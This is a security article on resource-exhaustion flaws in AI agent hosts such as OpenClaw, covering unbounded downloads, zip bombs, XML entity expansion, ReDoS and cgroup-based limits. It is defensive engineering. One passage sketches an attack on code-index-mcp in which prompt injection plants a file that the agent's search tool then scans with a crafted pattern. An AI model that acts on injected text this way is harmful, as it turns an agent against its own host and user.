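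The evidence that this would disable a real installation is thin. The reporter tested a small imitation of the handler with ten slow connections. They stayed open throughout the 15-second test, while a version with the shorter timeout closed them after five seconds. The test didn't show that the slow connections stopped genuine messages from arriving. OSV repeats the reporter's estimate that 50 slow senders could use up to 50 MB of memory, but at one byte a second, each would deliver only 30 bytes before the timeout, or about 1.5 KB in total. The attack would therefore have to exhaust connections rather than memory, and OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which is designed to keep many connections open at once. Fifty connections seems too few, though an attacker with many machines might get around the rate limit and open far more.

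### Size checks that came after the download

OpenClaw could also fetch media from a web address, and its `maxBytes` setting defined the largest acceptable file. OSV's *GHSA-j27p-hq53-9wgc* (2026) describes a function that loaded the entire response into memory before comparing its size with this setting. An attacker who controlled the remote server could exhaust the host's memory with one very large response. All versions before 2026.2.14 had the flaw.

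The flaw mattered when the response had a missing or incorrect Content-Length, the header in which a sender declares the size of the body in bytes. A host can't rely on this header, for several reasons:

- It is optional. A server can send a response in chunks, each with its own length, without announcing the total. Honest servers do this when they generate content as they go.
- The sender chooses the value, so it may be false.
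- Even a truthful value can mislead when the response is compressed, because it counts the compressed bytes. Many HTTP libraries unpack the response automatically, so 1 MB on the network can become far more in memory. (A separate flaw, in OSV's *GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj* (2026), concerned archives that expand when OpenClaw extracts them.)

A host can still refuse a file if the header gives a size over the limit. If the size is within the limit or missing, the host has to count the bytes as they arrive, after any decompression.

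For users who couldn't upgrade immediately, OSV suggests disabling media from web addresses or restricting it to a short list of trusted servers, and either should help. It also suggests a low `maxBytes` limit, but this would do little against an attacker who omits the header, because the vulnerable function checks the limit only after loading the file.

A similar fault affected chat attachments. OSV's *GHSA-rxxp-482v-7mrh* (2026) reports that OpenClaw didn't consistently enforce the configured size limit before downloading them. On some channels, the host fetched the whole file and then rejected it. Anyone who could send the assistant an attachment on an affected channel could trigger this. A third-party write-up, CVE Reports' *GHSA-RXXP-482V-7MRH* (2026), lists Discord, Telegram and Microsoft Teams among these channels. Versions up to 2026.2.21-2 had the fault, and the fix came in 2026.2.22.

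This kind of fault is easy to miss in testing. If a developer sets a 20 MB limit and sends a 50 MB file, OpenClaw rejects the file and the limit seems to work, although all 50 MB have already passed through memory. A useful test has to measure peak memory or count the bytes the host accepted before it closed the connection.

### Error responses

A download can also fail, and the server then returns an error code such as 404 (not found) with a body that explains the problem. OpenClaw read this body to include an extract in its own error message. OSV's *GHSA-4qwc-c7g9-4xcw* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.3.22 read it with no size limit. An attacker who got OpenClaw to request media from a hostile server could therefore send back an error several gigabytes long.

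The security company Miggo traces the problem to the function `readErrorBodySnippet`, which, despite its name, loaded the complete body of an error response. The same untrusted party controls the size of both the file and the error response, but developers can easily overlook the error response because they expect only the file to be large, and the error pages they see in testing are short.

The replacement reads only a limited prefix, which Miggo puts at about 8 KB. A prefix is enough here because the download has already failed and the text only helps someone diagnose the problem. For a file or a message, the host should reject anything over the limit, since half an archive or half a JSON document is usually useless. After reading a prefix, the host should also cancel the rest of the transfer, or the server can keep sending data.

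### Why the severity scores differ

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use and give different scores for the same flaw. The last two columns show the scores that different organisations assigned.

| Fault | Affected versions | Who could trigger it | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webhook bodies without a limit | Before 2026.2.13 | Anyone who could reach a webhook | 7.5 | 8.7 |
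| Bodies parsed before authentication | Up to 2026.3.1 | Anyone who could reach a webhook | 5.3 or 7.5 | 6.9 or 8.7 |
| Remote files read before the size check | Before 2026.2.14 | Whoever controlled the remote server | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Attachment limits enforced unevenly | Up to 2026.2.21-2 | Anyone who could send an attachment | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Error responses without a limit | Before 2026.3.22 | Whoever controlled the remote server | 5.3 | 6.9 or 8.2 |

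Most of the disagreement comes from whether the loss of availability is judged high or low. For a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network without an account or any action by the victim, CVSS 3.1 gives 7.5 if the loss is high and 5.3 if it is low. CVSS 4.0 gives 8.7 and 6.9.

The flaw in the handlers that parsed bodies before authentication has all four scores. OSV lists 7.5 under version 3.1 and 6.9 under version 4.0, so the same record lists the loss as both high and low. *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.2*, by VulnCheck, a security firm that also assigns CVE numbers, gives 8.7. GitLab's *GHSA-x4vp-4235-65hg* (2026) gives 5.3. GitLab has a second entry for the same flaw, *CVE-2026-32011* (2026), so counting entries without checking for duplicates would count the flaw twice.

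OSV rates the unlimited error responses 8.2, which reflects a high loss of availability and a small reduction because the attack depends on a precondition. VulnCheck's scores of 6.9 and 5.3, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-35633* (2026), reflect a low loss and no precondition. OSV rates the unevenly enforced attachment limits 8.7, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-32049* (2026) rates them 7.5, but the two scores agree after accounting for the CVSS version. CVE Reports gives 6.5, which would fit an attacker who needs an account or some help from the victim.

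For now, the scorers agree on the other two flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28478* (2026), on the webhook bodies, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-29609* (2026), on the remote files, each list VulnCheck's scores of 7.5 and 8.7. NVD's *CVE-2026-28478* (2026) shows the 8.7 but credits it to VulnCheck, because NVD had not yet scored the flaw under version 4.0.

Whether a flaw crashes the host or only delays messages depends on how much memory the machine has, so neither a high nor a low rating is right for every installation. CVSS 4.0 has a separate field for damage to other systems, and its value is "none" in every published 4.0 rating of these five flaws. The scores therefore seem to leave out the harm that memory exhaustion can do to other programs on the same computer.

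None of the five advisories reports an attack on a real installation. Each establishes that a fault existed and that a particular release fixed it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded "Exploitation: none" for the webhook bodies and remote files on 9 March 2026, and for the error responses on 14 April. It made these assessments within five days of the CVE records being published, so they are weak evidence about later months. CISA also tagged GitHub's advisory on the remote files as containing an exploit, presumably because it includes a short demonstration, so "none" can't mean that no method was public. Attacks of this kind may also go unnoticed, because a user whose assistant runs out of memory is likely to restart it and blame a bug.

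### One path at a time

OpenClaw added limits one path at a time. Version 2026.2.13 limited incoming webhook bodies, 2026.2.14 limited one function that fetched remote files, and 2026.2.22 limited chat attachments. Error responses had no limit until 2026.3.22. A developer who had just fixed one of these paths could reasonably have believed that OpenClaw now limited its input, but an attacker could still use any path that lacked a limit.

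A shared reading function makes this less likely, because one repair then covers every caller. But a handler can still call it with its own, weaker settings. The Feishu handler used a shared guard but took the limits from constants in its own file, and the repair changed the values elsewhere. The reporter of that flaw blames the handler's location in a plugin folder outside the core code. That explains the flaw only partly, since the February fix had covered Nextcloud Talk, whose code is also in a plugin folder. The omission would have been harder to make if 64 KB and 5 seconds had been the guard's defaults and a handler had to override them explicitly.

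Plugins can also bypass the shared code. Cybersecurity Help's *Resource exhaustion in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the bundled plugin for Tlon, another messaging service, downloaded media without the core clean-up or the core limits on file size and number of files. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41408* (2026) classifies this as disk exhaustion in versions before 2026.3.31. Without clean-up, the downloads can become full-lifecycle resources, like the undeleted files in the AgentDoS audit.

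Several later fixes changed the order in which handlers processed and authenticated requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-35626* (2026) reports that, until version 2026.3.22, the voice-call webhook stored request bodies before checking their signatures. The Microsoft Teams handler had a size limit from February and, according to the Feishu advisory, the tighter limits from March. However, OSV's *CVE-2026-41405* (2026) reports that it still parsed bodies before validating the sender's token until version 2026.3.31. A tight limit reduces the resources each unauthenticated sender can use, but the host still does work for every one of them.

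The same mistake occurred one step later, when the host checked whether the sender was allowed to use the assistant. A message can come from the real Telegram service but from someone the owner hasn't approved. OSV's *GHSA-h656-5vcf-cm23* (2026) describes how OpenClaw downloaded attachments from such senders and wrote them to disk before it checked their permission. It did the same for Zalo until version 2026.3.28, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33576* (2026). The owner would see that OpenClaw had rejected the message, but the file would already have used bandwidth and disk space.

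Voice calls needed further fixes because they also use WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and carry data in units called frames. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.31* describes an incomplete fix that still let outsiders send oversized frames before a call had properly started. Version 2026.4.9 had a similar flaw in its code for real-time calls, which the maintainers fixed in the next release, 2026.4.10. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.4.9 &lt; 2026.4.10* lists no earlier version as affected, so new code probably introduced the flaw.

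Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41399* (2026) reports another WebSocket flaw, in which OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.28 accepted any number of simultaneous unauthenticated connections. Preventing this required a limit on the total number of such connections, because a limit on frame size does not restrict how many can be open.

Operators can protect some handlers that lack a size limit by putting a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests and forwards them, in front of the agent. Nginx, a common choice, rejects request bodies larger than 1 MB by default, and that limit automatically applies to any new webhook behind it. A proxy for incoming requests doesn't limit the files that the agent downloads, so those need a shared download function that enforces a limit, and plugins need to use it.

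VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.6.1 Denial of Service via Remote Media URLs* appears to be the latest OpenClaw advisory of this kind up to December 2026, though there may be later ones among the hundreds on record. Remote media that arrives very slowly can tie up the gateway's workers. The attacker needs access to a configured input path, which partly explains the lower score of 6. OpenClaw had been adding size limits to its media downloads since February, but slow downloads apparently remained a problem until the June release.

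## Compressed archives and deeply nested files

A bounded read keeps an oversized file off the host, but it doesn't help when a small file uses excessive resources once opened. A 42 KB archive can unpack to 5.5 GB, and a search pattern of a dozen characters can occupy a processor core for weeks.

A coding agent opens compressed archives and deeply nested files during ordinary work. Package managers unpack dependencies from compressed archives. A Word document is a zip archive with XML files inside. Cloning a repository expands compressed data into a working folder. Searching a source tree runs a pattern over text that strangers wrote.

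### How a small archive becomes a large one

Most zip files use DEFLATE, a compression method that replaces repeated data with short references. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) gives its maximum output as 1,032 bytes for each byte of input. An ordinary 10 MB archive can therefore expand to about 10 GB.

A zip bomb is an archive built to exhaust the machine that unpacks it. Each layer of compression can expand by a factor of up to 1,032, so older zip bombs nested archives inside archives to multiply the output further. The best known, 42.zip, only works on software that keeps unpacking the inner layers, and most unzip programs stop after the first. Virus scanners unpack inner archives, but only a few layers deep, according to PortSwigger's *Decompression could give modern web apps a touch of the bends*.

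Fifield's archives have only one layer. A zip file ends with a directory that points to the data of each file, and Fifield made the files overlap so they all share one block of highly compressed data. His smallest example has 250 files and takes up 42,374 bytes. About half of those bytes are headers, and the other half is the shared block, which decompresses to 21.8 MB. Unpacking the archive writes the decompressed block 250 times, for a total of 5.46 GB.

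| Archive | Compressed size | After one round of unpacking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 KB | 0.6 MB (4.5 million GB if all six layers are unpacked) | 13 |
| zbsm.zip | 42 KB | 5.5 GB | 129,000 |
| zblg.zip | 9.9 MB | 281,000 GB | 28 million |
| zbxl.zip | 46 MB | 4.5 million GB | 98 million |

A larger archive has room for both more files and a larger shared block, so the output grows with the square of the archive's size. If *X* is that size in bytes, and each file needs 81 bytes of headers, Fifield's simplified formula gives an output of about 1,032*X*² / (4 × 81), or 3.2*X*². Doubling the archive quadruples the output, until it reaches the limits of the zip format. (The largest example uses a 64-bit extension of the format, which some programs don't support.)

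A cap on compressed size is a poor defence. A 20 MB limit on attachments would admit an archive that unpacks to 281,000 GB. A limit on nesting would not stop this archive either, because it contains no other archives.

### Why declared sizes cannot be relied on

Each entry in a zip file has a field for its uncompressed size, so a host could add up these sizes before unpacking anything. This would probably catch Fifield's archives, whose declared sizes seem to be accurate. But a declared size can be false, just like a Content-Length header. In the web version of *A better zip bomb*, Fifield compares seven zip parsers and finds that one, the standard Unix program UnZip, accepts a file whose declared size is too small. The check is safe only if the program that unpacks the archive also enforces the declared sizes.

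A separate checking program can also read a different list of files from a zip archive than the unpacking program does, because there is no single agreed method for finding the archive's directory. The host might then approve one list and unpack the other. Some formats, such as bzip2, don't record the uncompressed size, so the host has no stated size to check.

### Counting bytes during extraction

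The reliable method is a bounded read of the decompressor's output. This pseudocode also limits the number of entries and the nesting depth:

```
extract(archive, budget, depth):
    if depth > budget.max_depth:
        return abort()
    for each entry in archive:
        budget.entries = budget.entries + 1
        if budget.entries > budget.max_entries:
            return abort()
        for each piece of up to 64 KB decompressed from entry:
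            budget.bytes = budget.bytes + size(piece)
            if budget.bytes > budget.max_bytes:
                return abort()
            write piece to a temporary folder
        if entry is an archive that the task needs:
            extract(entry, budget, depth + 1)
```

Here `abort` ends the whole extraction and deletes the temporary folder. Nested archives share the outer archive's budget. With a 1 GB limit, the extractor would stop during the 46th of the 250 files in Fifield's smallest archive.

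The entry limit guards against archives full of empty files, which add nothing to the byte count but still take up entries in the file system. Each empty file needs only about 80 bytes of headers in the archive, so a 5 MB archive can hold some 60,000 of them.

Published default limits vary widely. The strict profile of openpack, a small library for reading zip-based formats, allows 100 entries and 20 MB in total, which would reject many legitimate software packages. zesven's *Resource Limits* gives defaults of a million entries and 1 TB, enough to fill most laptops. Archae, another extraction tool, has a setting for the minimum free disk space, which is useful because the right limit depends on the machine.

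As with downloads, a time limit is a weaker substitute for a size limit. Fifield tested his archives on a local copy of Mozilla's server for browser add-ons, which limits extraction time. The archives expanded as fast as the disk allowed until the process was killed by the server, which eventually deleted the extracted files.

Stopping the program that requested the work may not be enough either. Böck (2019) reported in *clamav*, a message to a security mailing list, that Fifield's files caused extremely long scans in the ClamAV virus scanner. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan didn't stop it from using the processor. On a machine that scans new files automatically, an agent might start such a scan just by downloading an archive.

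Documents can cause similar trouble. When Fifield renamed his 10 MB archive as a Word or OpenDocument file, LibreOffice repeatedly created and deleted temporary files of about 4 GB while it tried to identify the format. It eventually finished without filling the disk. PDF files also support DEFLATE, and Fifield cites a 2.6 KB PDF that contained 1 GB of data, compressed several times.

After Fifield published his work, the programmer Mark Adler wrote a patch for UnZip that detects overlapping files. Fifield regards such detection as a useful first pass, but argues that a host can't list every hostile construction and should limit the parser's time, memory and disk space from outside. That advice suits coding agents well because they usually unpack dependencies by running a package manager. The host can't change the package manager's extraction loop, but it can put a quota on the folder and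 a memory limit on the process.

### OpenClaw's two extractors

OpenClaw, the assistant whose message handling had no consistent size limits, also lacked strict resource limits in `extractArchive`, the function that unpacked ZIP and TAR files during installations and updates. An attacker could supply a crafted archive for one of these operations, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28452 Detail*, and unpacking it could use up processor time, memory and disk space.

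The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.13. According to OSV, the next release, 2026.2.14, limits the number of entries and the extracted size of an archive, and also the compressed size of ZIP files. The extractor now rejects any archive that exceeds a limit. OSV scores the flaw 6.5 under CVSS 3.1, lower than the 7.5 for the unlimited webhook bodies, because a user has to take part in the installation.

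Thirteen days after the first advisory, OSV's *GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227* (2026) described a way around the new limits. OpenClaw can install add-on packages called skills. For skills in the tar.bz2 format, the installer used separate code that called the system's `tar` program instead of the repaired function. A crafted skill could therefore bypass the limit on extracted size and a block on special entries. The format made this worse. Fifield measured a maximum compression ratio of about 1.4 million for bzip2, so a 1 MB skill could in principle expand to more than a terabyte.

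Version 2026.3.2 fixed the second flaw by applying the limits on archive size and entry count to every supported format, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-32044*. For users who couldn't upgrade, SentinelOne suggests either accepting only zip skills or setting disk quotas and memory limits for the whole OpenClaw process. The second option is better because it would also cover any extractor that lacks limits but hasn't been noticed yet.

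### XML entities that multiply

XML lets a document define an entity, a name that stands for a piece of text. The parser replaces every reference to the name with the text, which may contain references to other entities. In the well-known "billion laughs" document, the first entity is the word "lol", and each of nine further entities consists of ten references to the one before. The first of these expands to 10 copies of the word, the second to 100, and the ninth to a billion. Each copy takes three bytes, so a file of about 1 KB becomes 3 GB of text. A parser that stores two or four bytes per character needs 6 or 12 GB.

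A cap on file size does not protect against entity expansion. A limit on how deeply entities may refer to each other is also unreliable, because a single level of reference can produce a very large output. If a document defines one entity of 50,000 characters and refers to it 50,000 times, a file of roughly 200 KB expands to 2.5 GB.

The simplest protection is to refuse entity definitions in untrusted documents, since few XML files that a coding agent reads need them. If a task needs them, the parser has to count the characters that expansion produces and stop at a limit. Some XML libraries now have this limit built in, but an agent's tools may use several libraries, and an old version of any of them could lack it.

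A Git repository can multiply files in a similar way by reusing folders. Git stores identical content only once, and a folder can list the same subfolder many times under different names. Nine levels of ten entries each produce a billion files when Git writes out the working copy, although the clone downloads only a handful of small objects. The host needs to limit the disk space and the number of files in the workspace while Git is writing, because a cap on the download doesn't prevent this.

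### Markup nested too deeply

A parser for HTML, XML or JSON usually builds a tree in memory, with a node for each element. The AgentDoS audit used test files of about 100 MB with some 15 million nested layers, or roughly seven bytes per layer. A node takes far more than seven bytes, because it holds a name, attributes and links to its parent and children. At 400 bytes per node, a plausible figure for illustration, the tree needs 6 GB, more than the 4 GB that the audit's containers had by default.

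A much smaller file can also crash a parser if it is deeply nested. Many parsers use a function that calls itself for each inner element, and every unfinished call occupies part of the stack, a region of memory with a fixed maximum size, commonly 8 MB on Linux. If each call takes 100 bytes, about 80,000 levels exhaust the stack, and a JSON file can reach that depth with 80 KB of opening brackets.

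A size cap that excluded 80 KB files would also exclude much ordinary source code. A depth limit of a few hundred levels works better, provided that the parser checks it as each element opens, because a check on the finished tree comes too late. The depth limit protects the stack but not necessarily the memory, since 15 million elements side by side take about as much memory as 15 million nested ones. The parser therefore also needs a limit on the total number of nodes, or its process needs a memory limit.

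### Search patterns that take exponential time

A regular expression is a pattern for searching text. Many engines match it by backtracking, which means they try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if that fails, go back and try another. This becomes very slow when a repeated group contains another repeated element.

Suppose a pattern looks for one or more groups, each made of one or more letters "a", and then for a character that the text doesn't contain. A run of three letters can be grouped in four ways, as 3, 2+1, 1+2 or 1+1+1. A run of *n* letters can be grouped in 2^(*n*−1) ways, because each gap between letters either separates two groups or doesn't. The engine may try all of them before it reports no match. At 100 million attempts a second, 30 letters take about 5 seconds, 40 take an hour and a half, and 50 take 65 days.

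This problem, often called ReDoS, affected code-index-mcp, a tool server for coding agents. Its search tool, `search_code_advanced`, reads every file of a chosen type in a folder and its subfolders and matches a supplied pattern against them, according to VulDB's *johnhuang316 code-index-mcp Latest Denial of Service*. In the reporter's scenario, an attacker gets a file with a suitable run of letters into the folder, for instance through prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for instructions), and then calls the tool with a harmful pattern. OSV's *CVE-2026-10692* (2026), which probably covers the same flaw, lists versions up to 2.14.0 as affected and 2.14.1 as the fix.

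OSV locates that fault in `is_safe_regex_pattern`. OSV's *CVE-2026-10291* (2026) describes a similar flaw in claw-orchestrator, whose session search accepts patterns over the network, and points to `validateRegex`. Judging by their names, both functions were supposed to screen out bad patterns. Such screening is hard to get right because many different patterns can cause the blow-up.

According to the patch in SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10291*, version 3.7.1 of claw-orchestrator added RE2, a regular-expression engine that doesn't backtrack. Its matching time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, but it lacks a few features, such as matching an earlier part of the text again. The search program ripgrep also uses a non-backtracking engine by default, so an agent that searches with it is much less exposed to slow patterns.

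A vulnerable pattern can come from the software instead of the attacker, as when the official TypeScript toolkit for MCP generated one with nested repetition to match the addresses of certain resources. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-0621* reports that a single crafted address could drive the processor to 100% and hang the server for every client. Only servers that registered a particular type of address template and accepted untrusted clients were at risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-0621 Detail* lists versions up to 1.25.1 as affected, and 1.25.2 contains the fix.

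Other programs used outside text as a regular expression. OpenClaw did this with the details of Feishu users mentioned in a message, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.19* warns that a sender could block message processing. The agent framework PraisonAI compiled a caller's search query directly, with no timeout, which could block a thread for hundreds of seconds, according to Corgea's *PraisonAI Has ReDoS via Unvalidated User-Controlled Regex in MCPToolIndex.search_tools()*. A program that only needs to find literal text can escape the special characters so the engine treats them as ordinary ones.

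Caps on the length of the pattern or the file don't help, because a dozen-character pattern and 50 characters of text are enough to stall a search. If a search needs features that RE2 lacks, the host can run it in a separate process and kill that process after a few seconds. A timer inside the same program may never fire. Node.js, for example, runs JavaScript on one main thread by default, so a timer on that thread can't fire until the match finishes.

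## Memory and CPU use by the commands an agent runs

The external limits that Fifield recommends for archive parsers also suit the compilers, test suites and package managers that a coding agent runs. Choosing sensible values requires measurements of what these commands normally use.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded memory and processor use once a second while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. There were 144 runs of 111 different tasks, though the study counts them as 144 tasks. The model GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics processor, attempted all 111, and Claude Haiku 4.5, running in the cloud, attempted 33 of them.

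### Time spent outside the model

The model's reasoning took 40–45% of the total time. The other 55–60% went to starting the container and the agent (31–48%) and to tool calls (13–24%). An earlier summary on the project's website, eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup*, gives 56–74% for the time outside the model. Most of the difference is in the Haiku runs, where calls to a sub-agent (a second agent that takes over part of the task) average 100 seconds in the summary and 18 in the paper. The earlier figure may include sub-agents' reasoning in tool time.

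Even the corrected share is a poor guide to how much time commands take on a developer's laptop, because much of it is start-up time for container images of 3 GB or more, which an agent running directly on the laptop doesn't need. The start-up share is also hard to reconcile with eunomia-dev's average of 26.5 seconds to start a container, which is only about 8% of an average Haiku run. The memory measurements matter more for the safety of the host.

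### Which commands cause the memory peaks

Claude Code itself used a steady 185 MB or so. Commands raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the Haiku runs, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB. In the GLM runs, however, a third of the bursts came outside tool calls, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain why.

Among the common types of command, test suites added the most memory. In the Haiku runs, 95% of test commands added no more than 518 MB, compared with about 233 MB for package installation. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, and looking through files added 4.5 MB. All of these commands went through the same shell tool, so a limit based on the tool's name would be the same for a test suite as for a file listing.

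The paper's best-known number, a peak-to-average memory ratio of 15.4, is the maximum and comes from one run on the medical-imaging library pydicom, where memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. The abstract presents it as if it described coding agents in general, and a table compares it with typical ratios of about 1.5 for short cloud functions and 2–3 for microservices. The paper gives no median for the agent runs. The smallest peak in the study was 197 MB, barely above Claude Code's own memory use, so that run's ratio must have been close to 1. The study measured memory only once a second, which can miss shorter spikes, so some true peaks may have been higher.

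The peaks are also hard to predict. The number of exchanges with the model correlated with a run's duration but hardly at all with its peak memory. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and each produced a different solution. A host therefore can't derive a tight limit from the previous run of the same task.

### Retries that accumulate memory

An agent that fixes a bug typically runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry group whenever the agent issued the same test command at least three times in a row. They found such groups in 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, with up to 56 consecutive repeats. Memory use rose gradually over these repeats, and up to 502 MB was not released.

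A memory limit that is high enough for the first test run can therefore be too low for a later one. Suppose the limit is 1 GB, Claude Code uses 185 MB and the tests add 518 MB. The first run leaves about 300 MB free. Once earlier attempts have left 502 MB behind, running the same tests brings the total to 1.2 GB, which is over the limit.

The remedy for the leftover memory depends on what occupies it, which the paper doesn't identify. The kernel frees a process's private memory when the process exits, so what remains could be memory held by background processes that the tests left running, a growing history inside the agent, or file data that the kernel keeps cached. Cached file data is mostly harmless, because the kernel can drop it when memory runs short. Leftover processes need to be stopped, and the history needs its own limit, as in the AgentDoS audit.

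### Kernel limits for a group of processes

Linux can limit a whole group of processes through control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, explains that a new process starts in the same cgroup as the process that created it. A command and all its workers therefore share one allowance, whereas the per-process limits of `setrlimit()` apply to each process separately. Cgroups form a tree, and a group can't exceed a limit set on any group above it. The limits described below are all off by default.

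**`memory.high`** sets the memory use above which the kernel slows a group's processes and tries to reclaim memory, by dropping cached file data or moving other data to swap space on disk. The kernel never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and in extreme conditions memory use can still go over it. A command that needs more memory may run very slowly for a long time, so Heo recommends this limit when another program is watching and can grant more memory or end the command.

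**`memory.max`** is the hard limit. If the group reaches it and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in that group. It might kill a database that the tests depend on and leave the tests running, which would produce confusing errors. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill the whole group. Swap has a separate limit, `memory.swap.max`. If it isn't set, a group at its memory limit can keep growing on disk.

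**`cpu.max`** limits how much processor time a control group can use in each period. A limit of 200,000 microseconds per 100,000-microsecond period allows the equivalent of two cores. Once the group has used its share, the kernel pauses it until the next period but doesn't kill it, so an endless loop can run forever at the permitted speed.

**`pids.max`** limits the total number of processes and threads. At the limit, attempts to start another fail. A memory limit alone isn't enough, because a program that keeps copying itself can use up the system's process IDs before it uses much memory.

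**`io.max`** limits how fast a group reads from or writes to a disk, in bytes or operations per second. It keeps the disk responsive for other programs but doesn't limit the space used. A group restricted to writing 10 MB a second can still write 864 GB in a day, which is enough to fill many disks, and months of writing at that rate can wear them out.

### Disk quotas and timeouts

Cgroups have no control for disk space, so the host needs a file system quota. XFS, a common Linux file system, supports project quotas, which cap the total size of a directory tree. Oracle's *Setting Project Quota Limits* shows how to give a directory a hard limit of 10 GB. When a program exceeds such a quota, its write fails but the program keeps running, according to the documentation for Mesos, an Apache cluster manager. The agent can then see the error and delete files.

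Docker's code for container quotas, documented on pkg.go.dev, returns an error if the underlying file system isn't XFS, and many Linux machines use ext4 by default. A workable substitute is a small partition or fixed-size virtual disk for the agent's workspace.

A quota on the workspace also does not cover anything the commands write elsewhere, such as package caches in the home folder. On many systems `/tmp` is held in memory, and the kernel counts files there towards the memory limit of the control group that created them. A command that unpacks a large archive into `/tmp` may therefore run out of memory while the disk is almost empty.

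A command that waits forever uses little memory or processor time, so it needs a wall-clock timeout, which counts elapsed time whether or not the command is working. If the host kills only the shell when the time runs out, any test workers and database the shell started can keep running, and the next attempt adds another set. Killing the child processes one at a time is unreliable because they can start new processes in the meantime. Writing 1 to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and its subgroups, including those still being created.

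This pseudocode puts these controls around one command. The values are only illustrations:

```
run_command(command):
    group = create_cgroup(inside = session_group)
    group.memory.high = 1.5 GB
    group.memory.max = 2 GB
    group.memory.swap.max = 0.5 GB
    group.memory.oom.group = 1
    group.cpu.max = 2 cores
    group.pids.max = 500

    start command inside group
    wait until command exits or 10 minutes pass
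    group.cgroup.kill = 1
    wait until group is empty

    report = exit code, peak memory, number of kills
    remove group
    return output and report
```

The function kills the group even if the command finished normally, which removes any background processes left by a test run. An agent sometimes needs such a process, for example a development server to query in the next step. The host would have to start that process in a longer-lived group. The agent program belongs in a separate group within the session, so that a runaway test can't get it killed. The session group that contains these groups needs its own memory limit, because several commands may run at once.

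### How many agents fit on one machine

Operators who run many agents on one server have to decide how much memory to reserve for each. If agents use 200 MiB on average and the peak-to-average ratio of 15.4 applies to all of them, each agent peaks at 3,080 MiB. A machine with 64 GiB (65,536 MiB) then has room for 21 agents if the operator reserves the peak for each one, or 327 if the operator reserves the average.

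With 21 agents, the machine can't run out of memory as long as no agent exceeds its assumed peak, but average use is only 4.1 GiB and about 94% of the memory sits idle. With 327 agents, average use leaves only 136 MiB free, so one test suite that needs another 2,880 MiB exhausts the memory. If each agent has a hard limit of 200 MiB, the kernel kills the test suite, and also the agent if they share a group. Without limits on individual agents, the whole machine runs short of memory, and the kernel may kill a process that belongs to someone else.

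Most operators would choose a number in between and rely on the agents not peaking together. Zheng and colleagues report that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time, so for a rough estimate we can assume that each agent is at its peak 2% of the time, independently of the others, and uses 200 MiB otherwise.

| Agents | Memory use with no agent at its peak | Simultaneous peaks that fit | Share of time when memory runs out |
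|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.1 GiB | 21 | None |
| 100 | 19.5 GiB | 15 | Less than a billionth |
| 200 | 39.1 GiB | 8 | 2% |
| 327 | 63.9 GiB | 0 | 99.9% |

A hundred agents look very safe, but two hundred do not. Since a memory peak lasts a second or two, running out of memory 2% of the time means running out at least once every couple of minutes.

The calculation depends heavily on agents peaking independently. Agents that start together on similar tasks are likely to reach their test runs together, and in the study the peaks clustered around two-thirds of the way through a run. An attacker who can send the same heavy request to 16 of the 100 agents would exhaust the machine. An operator who overcommits memory, promising agents more than the machine has, therefore still needs a limit on each agent and a plan for when too many peak at once.

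The estimate is also pessimistic because it applies the ratio from the most extreme run in the study to every agent. Many tasks never come near 3 GiB, but the operator can't tell in advance which ones will, and pydicom's peak was even higher, at 4,060 MB.

### What fixed limits cost

Tight limits also make agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model under six configurations on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each have a recommended amount of memory and processor time. In the strictest configuration, the container was guaranteed the recommended amount and killed if it went over.

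Infrastructure errors, such as containers killed for a brief memory spike, affected 5.8% of tasks under this strict rule, 2.1% when containers could use up to three times the recommendation, and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate barely changed between the strict rule and the threefold allowance, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost 4 percentage points from the threefold allowance to no cap, and was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strict rule. With more memory, the agent could install large packages or run heavy test suites that would not fit within a smaller allowance.

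On one statistics task, some models began by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with the standard library, which needed far less memory. The agents that ran out could have done the same, but only if they had known that they needed to save memory.

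Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the kill threshold separately, with a gap between them for short spikes. The Terminal-Bench team later used the same approach for version 4.0, first running tasks with ample headroom and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. For a shared host, this suggests reserving a moderate amount per agent and allowing bursts to perhaps three times that. The right multiple depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues like those in Zheng and colleagues' study, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

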